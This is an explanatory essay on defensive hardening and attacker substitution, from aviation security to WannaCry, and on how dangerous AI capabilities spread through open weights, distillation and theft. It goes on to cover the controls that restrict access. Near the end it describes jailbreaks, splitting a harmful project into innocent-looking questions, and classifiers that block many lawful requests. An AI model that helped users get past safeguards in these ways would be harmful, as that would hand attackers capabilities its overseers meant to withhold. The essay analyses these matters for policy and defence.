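Most hijackers were not terrorists. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analysed 828 hijackings and attempted hijackings from before 1986 in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. About a third of the hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, and only about 15% of cases involved the political or social demands that they classed as terrorist. The researchers measured how quickly each attempt followed the one before, and how much that rate changed after February 1973. Their estimates, converted into percentages, are below.

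| Hijackings | Number of cases | Rate of new attempts after February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | Down 61% |
| Flights from the United States | 265 | Down 80% |
| Flights from other countries | 556 | Down 48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | Down 62% |
| Not terrorist | 700 | Down 63% |
| Terrorist | 123 | Down 47%, not statistically significant |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings, but their data don't establish this. With only 123 cases, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a sixth. They acknowledge that the difference between terrorists and other hijackers is statistically weak. They also could not separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of two other policies that began in the same two months.

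A hijacker who wanted to get to Cuba had no obvious substitute for hijacking, but a group that wanted publicity had several, such as kidnapping a diplomat. Substitution is therefore a bigger problem when attackers can achieve their aims in more than one way, and a count of hijackings alone will not include the attacks that replace them.

Even so, the new measures probably prevented many hijackings. Eleven took place between 1973 and 1976, and the economist William Landes, whose 1978 study Dugan and colleagues summarise, estimated that without the measures there would have been 41 to 67 more, mostly of American aircraft.

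In a 1986 study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972, which Dugan and colleagues also describe, Robert Holden found that each successful hijacking for ransom or a similar demand led on average to two more attempts. Unsuccessful hijackings had no such effect. This is evidence that fortification can reduce the number of attempts, by discouraging imitators, as well as their success rate.

### Embassies and the people inside them

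The United States strengthened the security of its embassies in October 1976. According to Sandler, attacks on American diplomatic targets then fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. Enders and Sandler found that over the long run terrorists took fewer hostages inside buildings but carried out more assassinations. Many of the victims were diplomats and soldiers who had left their protected compounds.

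In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but that fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats does not appear to reduce attacks on them. They searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism for policy evaluations and based these conclusions on seven non-medical ones that were at least moderately rigorous.

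The disagreement may arise from different definitions of the target. If attackers shoot ambassadors in the street instead of storming embassies, attacks on embassies fall, but attacks on diplomats may not.

The seven studies are also not fully independent. Enders was an author of three, and five relied mainly on the same set of chronologies of terrorist incidents. An error in those chronologies would affect most of what researchers believe about substitution.

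Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, used a different database to follow groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. They found both switching and what criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, in which a defence also reduces attacks that it does not directly prevent. Studies of ordinary crime also often find both effects.

### Cockpit doors

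The hijackers of September 2001 had passed through airport screening. Regulators responded by requiring reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from inside. The US government also expanded its Federal Air Marshal Service, which places armed officers on some flights.

In 2008, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared hardened cockpit doors with air marshals. They estimated that the doors reduced risk by 16.67% at a cost of $40 million a year, while the marshals reduced it by 1.67% for $900 million, according to Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008). Their abstract, which appears in Infowarrior's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of US Aviation Security*, puts the cost per life saved at $800,000 for the doors and $180 million for the marshals. It puts the amount society is willing to pay per life saved at $1 million to $10 million.

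These costs depend heavily on how often attacks would happen without the doors or marshals. The published figures imply that the doors save 50 lives a year and the marshals five, from a starting risk of 300 deaths a year, or roughly one attack on the scale of September 2001 every decade. If such an attack would happen only once a century, the cost per life saved would rise to $8 million for the doors, which is still within the acceptable range, and $1.8 billion for the marshals.

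The percentages are also uncertain, because there were too few attacks to measure them directly. Stewart and Mueller later estimated that the marshals reduce risk by only 0.2%, as reported in Mershon Center's *Mueller, Stewart publish new book*. This is about an eighth of their earlier figure, which makes the case for doors over marshals even stronger. A door protects every flight the aircraft makes, including those without a marshal on board.

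In March 2015 the same kind of door helped the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, kill 150 people. The captain left the cockpit during the cruise, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, according to the timeline in *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. The co-pilot kept the door locked while someone outside sounded the entry buzzer and then knocked for three and a half minutes. The BEA concluded in *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* that the door, which was designed to resist intruders, had made it impossible to enter before the aircraft hit the mountains.

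They still recommended no change to the doors. FlightGlobal reported that they considered an attack from outside the cockpit the greater danger. Euronews' *Germanwings crash* (2016) reported that they thought no system could prevent threats from both sides of the door. European regulators instead recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, which makes it harder for one person to act alone.

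A locked cockpit door protects the aircraft only if the person behind it is trustworthy. The Independent reported that a private doctor had advised the Germanwings co-pilot to seek treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before he deliberately crashed the plane in 2015, and that the airline did not know. If the official account of the 2001 anthrax letters is right, laboratory controls have the same weakness, because that attacker also had authorised access.

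### Sealed medicine bottles

In the autumn of 1982, poisoned Tylenol capsules killed seven people in the Chicago area. Prosecutors never charged anyone with the murders. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, recalled about 31 million bottles. In November the Food and Drug Administration ordered manufacturers to package most non-prescription medicines so that a buyer could see whether anyone had opened them.

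The tamper-evident seals went on every bottle, so the authorities did not have to predict which shop a poisoner would choose. Each seal cost a few cents, and very few other defences cover so many targets so cheaply. A determined person can still open a sealed bottle, but it is hard to do so without leaving a trace, and customers can check for one themselves.

Poisonings continued despite the seals. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule. Within days Johnson & Johnson stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules and promoted solid tablets instead. That June, poisoned capsules of Excedrin, another company's painkiller, killed two people in Washington State. Regulators later required extra sealing for the capsules that other companies still sold. As with the improvements to airport screening, each change removed a weakness that an attacker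 had already used.

Deaths from tampering have remained rare since then, but they were also rare before 1982, so we can't tell how many the seals prevented. The rules probably made another attack like the Chicago poisonings harder, since customers in 1982 could not tell that anything was wrong with the bottles.

### Computer worms and WannaCry

A software company can protect its customers even more cheaply than a drug company, because it can write one fix and send copies to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe how this helped against worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit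 that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

The WannaCry worm of 2017 shows the limits of this approach, because a fix was available before the attack began.

- On 14 March, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in the versions of Windows that it still supported.
- On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw. The US National Security Agency had developed the tool in secret and lost control of it.
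- On 12 May, WannaCry began to spread with the help of that tool, locking people's files and demanding payment.

Owners of supported computers therefore had 59 days to install the patch, including four weeks in which the tool was public, but many did not install it. The worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and estimates of the damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

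The worm disrupted about a third of the 236 trusts that ran England's public hospitals and other health services. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost of the attack at £92 million. More than half of the disrupted trusts had no infected computers, but some of these had shut down their own systems as a precaution.

Obsolete computers were a small part of the problem worldwide, though they got much of the blame at the time. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected machines it could observe ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. In England, the National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation was using unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. In March and April, the health service's technology agency had warned organisations to install the patch.

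Hospitals had understandable reasons to delay patching. A patch can stop other software from working, so a hospital may have to test it first on scanners and laboratory equipment that staff need every day. Each hospital could reasonably think a short delay carried little risk, but thousands of such delays left the worm many computers to infect.

WannaCry slowed within hours because a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. Six weeks later another program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw that WannaCry had used. It could also reach patched computers from an infected machine on the same network, so one unpatched computer could endanger the rest. American officials estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion. The delay between the release of a patch and its installation is a greater concern in 2026 because AI can speed up the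 search for flaws.

### What makes a target easier to harden

Hardening is easier when there are few targets, or when one authority can set a standard for all of them. Regulators could order reinforced doors for a few thousand aircraft, and a single packaging rule covered every pharmacy in the United States. Diplomats were harder to protect because the government could strengthen its embassies but not every street their staff used. Microsoft could write one patch for Windows, but millions of owners each had to install it.

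Hardening is also more likely to work when whoever pays for it gets most of the benefit. Johnson & Johnson had a valuable brand to rescue, and customers could see the seal on the bottle. A hospital that delays a patch saves its own staff time, but some of the risk falls on other organisations that its computers might infect. Pandemic defences have a similar problem, because protecting one person also protects others who pay nothing. In such cases a government usually has to require the defence or pay for it.

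Softer targets matter most when the attacker does not care which target he hits. Airport screening left terrorists free to kidnap people elsewhere, and embassy walls left them free to attack diplomats outside. Worms make this problem worse because they search for unprotected computers automatically, so the attacker can switch targets without effort. Patching 90% of computers may slow a worm down, but the worm will still find the unpatched ones.

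As with controls on explosives, society can still be better off when attackers switch to another kind of attack. Sandler accepts that security spending brings a return if it diverts an attack to a place where fewer people die, and warns that doing nothing would let terrorists carry out their most damaging plan. Defenders therefore need to compare the harm from the attack they prevented with the harm from its likely substitute. Metal detectors did poorly by this measure in the 1970s because the kidnappings that replaced hijackings caused more casualties. They would do much better if the hijackers they stopped had planned to crash the aircraft into a city.

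### The attacks that nobody sees

Deterred attacks are rarely recorded, so researchers have to estimate how many hijackings would have happened without metal detectors. Landes's range of 41 to 67 assumes that earlier patterns would have continued, and would be wrong if hijacking had been about to decline anyway.

The data also leave out some failed attempts. The American aviation authority's list, which Dugan and colleagues used, counts a hijacking only if the hijacker got past the security gates, so it omits anyone guards caught with a gun at the checkpoint. The fall in recorded attempts after 1973 therefore reflects both people who never tried and people who were stopped at the checkpoint.

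Rare attacks are even harder to learn from. Nobody has repeated the attacks of September 2001 in the 25 years since, but this is weak evidence that the new cockpit doors worked. If attacks like these happened on average once every 30 years without any new defences, there would still be about a 43% chance of seeing none in 25 years. Passengers also changed their behaviour, since they now had reason to fight a hijacker instead of waiting for a ransom negotiation, and this would have reduced the risk even with the old doors.

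Better evaluation could settle some of these questions, but governments have seldom paid for it. According to CrimeSolutions' *Metal detectors and security screenings*, the studies Lum and colleagues reviewed covered airport measures from the early 1970s but none introduced after 2001. US spending on homeland security outside the defence budget rose from $9 billion a year in 2000 to $32 billion a year by 2005.

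## Why do dangerous AI capabilities become cheap and widely available?

A given level of AI capability does not stay scarce the way fissile material does. Training the most capable model of the day has become more expensive, but the cost of matching any earlier model has fallen quickly. A government trying to keep a dangerous capability from attackers is therefore restricting something that gets cheaper every year.

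### The frontier and a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. To learn how close anyone is to human-level AI, a government can monitor the largest training runs, which may need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and which few companies can afford. It is harder to guard against models that could help a novice attack the power grid, because the government has to track every model at or above that level of capability, including cheap imitations of last year's best models.

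Export controls on chips may limit how many organisations build giant computing clusters, but Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and catch less. Nuclear technology has not gone this way, but she writes that an AI task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found an even shorter interval, reporting in *Open-weight models* that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within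 a year.

This difference creates the adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer:

- Developers can delay the spread of a particular capability, for example by keeping a new model private and publishing an equivalent only months or years later.
- Researchers can forecast a capability before it arrives, so that preparation starts earlier. Some companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

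Suppose a capability reaches the frontier in January and appears in a downloadable model in June, giving defenders five months to prepare. If forecasters had predicted the capability the previous July, and the developer had held back the downloadable model until December, defenders would have had 17 months. The six months gained from forecasting are less useful than they seem, because a government may not spend money on a threat that no model yet poses.

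### Why the cost falls

Pilz, Heim and Brown worked out the economics behind this pattern in 2023, adapting an earlier analysis of training data by Tucker and colleagues. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Money buys computation, meaning a number of arithmetic operations, and computation produces performance. They write this as

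*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

where *i* is the money invested, *f_h* converts money into computation, *f_a* converts computation into performance, and *p* is the performance that results. Better chips improve *f_h* and better algorithms improve *f_a*.

When either function improves, a developer can reach the same performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who spends as much as before gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. The access effect can be very large. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year.

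They illustrate both effects with a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large company is the first to train a model with a new "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the smaller firm can train one too, and later so can the individual. By then the large company's models are well beyond X, so it still leads even though all three have X.

Real companies have also raised their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. This kind of spending can widen the leaders' advantage, but it doesn't stop X from spreading. The danger to a city whose power grid is the target depends on whether the attackers have X, not on how far ahead the leaders are.

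Secrecy slows the access effect somewhat. OpenAI described its methods in detail when it released GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. When companies do not publish their improvements, others have to invent them independently, hire people who know them or wait for a leak.

### How long the fall takes

If the cost of a fixed capability falls by the same factor every year, then

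*cost after t years = initial cost ÷ (yearly efficiency factor)^t*

and the time to reach a given price is

*t = log(initial cost ÷ target cost) ÷ log(yearly efficiency factor)*

Suppose a company spends $100 million to train the first model with a dangerous capability, and a small group of attackers can afford $100,000. The cost has to fall a thousandfold before the group can train one too. If it falls by a factor of three each year, it will be about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, and $100,000 after about 6.3.

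Estimates of the yearly factor vary widely. The 3x figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6x as its main estimate, from a statistical model that relates computation, capability and time. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, in which developers refine a model's skills after pre-training.

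| Yearly factor | Basis of the estimate | Time from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues: pre-training, 2012–2023 | 6.3 years |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*: statistical model | 3.9 years |
| 16x | MIRI: median across capability levels, 2023–2025 | 2.5 years |
| 60x | MIRI: weighted mean across capability levels, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

The last two rows use the same data. For each level of capability, MIRI's analyst drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least computation so far, and used the line's slope as the rate. The median rate is 16x, and an average with subjective weights is 60x. For the following year, the analyst expected about 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2x and 200x.

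The estimates vary partly because data is scarce. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, it would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Any estimate drawn from a handful of models has a milder form of this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared individual models directly and found rates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x, but described the method as quite unreliable.

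An Epoch AI analyst guesses that the rate is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. In the hypothetical case, that means three years, though anything from under two years to ten is plausible. This range is too wide for planners to set a deadline, but it suggests that the price of training will not provide decades of protection.

These factors describe computation, which is itself getting cheaper, so the cost in dollars should fall a little faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves by about 1.3x a year. Including this shortens the slowest estimate from 6.3 years to 5.1 and barely changes the fastest.

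Other considerations suggest a slower fall. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at real work, so benchmark scores may exaggerate progress. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in a very small run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The researchers extrapolated a long way from these tiny runs to commercial ones, but if the pattern holds, a group with $100,000 would gain less from new methods than the formula implies.

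### Routes that avoid the cost of training

Attackers rarely need to train a model themselves. The easiest alternative is to download one that a company has published, because the company has already paid for the training.

Companies publish weights for commercial and political reasons that have little to do with attackers. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, summarises a September 2026 analysis of these reasons by the research firm RedMonk. Nvidia hopes that free models will sell more of its chips, Alibaba uses them to attract customers to its cloud services, and the Chinese government supports open-weight developers as part of its plan to lead in AI by 2030. These incentives can change. Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, while OpenAI published open weights again after years of closed models. RedMonk also found that developers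 are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than for safety reviews.

A company can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of the model it imitated and took about 3% as much computation to train. Someone has to build the stronger model first, so distillation mainly helps followers catch up. Keeping weights private does not prevent distillation, since a paying customer can collect a closed model's answers.

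Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in July 2026. Less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were improperly distilling American models, and suggested it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. AI developers generally complain of a breach of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights. People also disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.

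Theft may be the fastest route. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments and major terrorist groups may try to break into a developer's systems to copy a model's weights. A thief's costs depend on the developer's security, not the price of training, so a theft could end the adaptation buffer as soon as the model exists. But it would not necessarily make the capability widely available, because a government that stole a model might guard its copy as carefully as the developer did.

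People can also make an existing model more capable without retraining it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. A user can let the model do more computation on each problem. One such technique allowed a small open-weight model to match o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. A programmer can also write software that gives the model tools, splits a job into steps or coordinates several copies of the model. Google used this approach for Big Sleep, the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.

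These methods cost little compared with training, and Goemans and colleagues point out that once a method is known, it spreads freely. The methods also make the adaptation buffer harder to measure, because a model that seemed safe when its developer published the weights may become dangerous six months later, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Some gains spread less easily, such as those from combining a model with classified data, since few people have the data.

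### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The best evidence on the length of the buffer comes from comparing open-weight models with older closed ones. If a new open-weight model performs as well as a closed model released five months earlier, it trails by five months.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight models with those of frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

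AISI used two types of test. Its narrow tasks each test one specific skill, and their difficulty ranges from a level suited to people with little security knowledge to one suited to experts with more than ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

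AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack on its own. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

AISI trusts the ranges less because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell from the result whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep to a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders, so a good score is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-protected company.

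The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model independently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. GLM-5.2's overall capabilities resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a benchmark that measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more advanced Anthropic model.

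Measurements of general capability give similar lags. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as slightly wider than the gap of about three months in October 2025. By AISI's measure, the cyber lag had shrunk over a similar period, so there is no single trend across capabilities.

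Newer results do not show the cyber lag continuing to shrink. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Closed models may have widened their lead after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI says made some of the largest jumps it has seen. Epoch AI and AISI also use different tests, so the higher figure may not reflect a real change.

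The newest general figure comes from a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, which scores every model on the same version of an index. According to a summary in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, which uses data to 3 December 2026, open models mostly lag closed ones by two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was only 64 days older. This figure deserves less weight than the government tests because HeadTopics is a news aggregator summarising another outlet's report.

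| Who measured | What they measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber capabilities, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capabilities, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
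| Raschka, in HeadTopics | General index | December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test they have seen, even unintentionally. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. Four months may therefore underestimate the lag on unfamiliar work, which a real attack would usually involve.

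All these lags are much shorter than the times in the invented training example. If training costs fell 6x a year, a model that cost $100 million would still cost about $35 million to reproduce after seven months. Even at 60x a year, it would cost about $9 million. A small group can have the capability within months only because a well-funded company builds a similar model and gives it away. If those companies stopped publishing their best models, and nobody stole or leaked the weights, small groups would have to wait until they could afford the training themselves, which could take years instead of months.

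An attacker who downloads a model still has to run it, and the largest models need expensive hardware. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the general lag of open-weight models at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Mozilla's own setup for running Kimi K3 used at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle.

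Renting hardware makes it easier to run AI models, although it gives the cloud company a chance to notice a suspicious customer. AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for closed models that performed roughly as well.

The hardware requirement also falls over time. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compared scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one fixed score fell about tenfold in a year. Mozilla's earlier report, described in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, found that using a model as good as GPT-4 became 50 times cheaper in three years. A capability can therefore spread in stages, first to people who can pay for a cluster of chips and later to anyone with a good home computer.

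### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Some people reply that the frontier is what matters. If defenders always have newer models than attackers, they can find and fix software flaws before attackers discover them with older models, or design a vaccine against a virus that attackers created with an older model's help. Pilz and colleagues make a version of this argument. They add that a large company can run many more copies of its model than an attacker can, which helps even when both models are equally good.

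Toner accepts that this can partly work in some cases. She argues that defending with frontier models is one good use of the adaptation buffer, but not a reason to try to stop the spread of models altogether. Many useful preparations, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how to restore services after a cyberattack, don't require AI.

A newer model protects people only after someone acts on its discoveries. Using a frontier model to find the WannaCry flaw sooner would have helped only if the organisations that were slow to install the patch had used the extra time to do so.

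Defenders may also be unable to use the best model. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came under attack in 2026, it tried to use closed frontier models to defend itself. Their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT, so the company used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models instead.

The argument is weakest for biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They also point out that a lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. If an older model is already good enough to help with an attack, and a newer one is hardly better at preventing it, the defender gains little from the newer one.

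## Which controls can restrict access to dangerous AI, and what do they cost?

Governments and developers can restrict access to the chips that train and run AI models and to the models' weights (the files that contain them), and can limit what users can get a model to do. Each kind of control stops some attackers, but all of them lose most of their effect once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. Until then, they delay attackers but place some burden on people who use AI lawfully.

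*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends all three, under the names compute security, information security and AI security. The approach is borrowed from controls on weapons of mass destruction, with advanced chips treated like enriched uranium. The controls are meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, while the threat of sabotage is meant to restrain rival great powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect every control to leak, so they recommend several layers.

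### Chips

Under one proposal, anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a licence listing the chips, the buyer and any intended transfers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, could run the scheme. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. A buyer who diverted chips would risk fines, prosecution or a ban on future purchases.

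The chips could also report their own location. A chip exchanges signals with landmarks at known places and measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the landmark is at most 150 kilometres away. Measurements from several landmarks can place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Manufacturers could also make chips stop working without regular authorisation, or connect only to approved chips, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, but don't expect them to stop smuggling.

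Chip controls can limit who trains a frontier model, because the computing cluster needed is hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and conclude that chip controls substantially limit what terrorists can do, citing a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train models and their benchmark performance. That conclusion holds for a group that has to train its own model, but not for one that downloads a finished model and runs it on eight chips in a basement, as in Toner's example.

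Chip controls still limit the scale of an attack. A group with eight chips can run only a few copies of a capable model, while a data centre can run thousands. That could matter a lot to a criminal gang trying to break into many companies at once, but it would matter less to someone planning a biological attack, who might need only one copy of the model and plenty of time.

### Model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, without the developer's monitoring or filters. The developer has to do most of the work to prevent this, but governments can help by testing its defences and warning it about hackers' methods. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attackers that a company at each level could probably keep out.

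| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

A company can make a model's weights harder to steal by keeping few copies, letting few employees read them and requiring two people to approve access. It can also limit how fast data leaves its network. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying them out takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

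Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way, as part of a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders, but not against state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so it roughly matched RAND's third level. Companies disclose little about their security, partly because the details would help thieves, and outsiders can rarely confirm what level a company has reached.

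Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could keep out the most capable states. Doing so might take years of extreme effort, and companies would have to remove many of their best researchers. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release a model for ideological reasons.

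They also argue that publishing a dangerous model could do far more harm than letting a rival superpower steal it, since the superpower is much less likely than a terrorist group to build a biological weapon. That is probably right, but the superpower could then lose the model to others, as the US National Security Agency lost the hacking tool later used in the WannaCry attack.

Better weight security places almost no burden on lawful users. It mostly affects employees, especially if companies adopt proposals to run deeper background checks and share information about staff fired as security risks. Weight security stops restricting access as soon as another developer publishes an equally capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. A single country with a capable developer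 could defeat such an agreement by not joining.

### Safeguards and false alarms

Most attackers will never gain access to a company's servers, but they can open an account. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

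Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards that include refusal training, monitoring and classifiers. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the damage from jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards), because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only tasks that are unlikely to do harm. A "universal" jailbreak would be much more serious because it would unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. Nobody had found one in Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

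Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more lawful requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests about computer security in a day, of which 100 come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 lawful ones. If the developer makes the classifier stricter to catch the last harmful request, and it then wrongly blocks 5% of the others, it will stop about 50,000 lawful requests, many of them from people trying to repair software.

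### Checking the user instead of the request

A classifier has trouble judging requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender. Users can falsely claim a good purpose, and an attacker can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as a confirmed job at a research institute.

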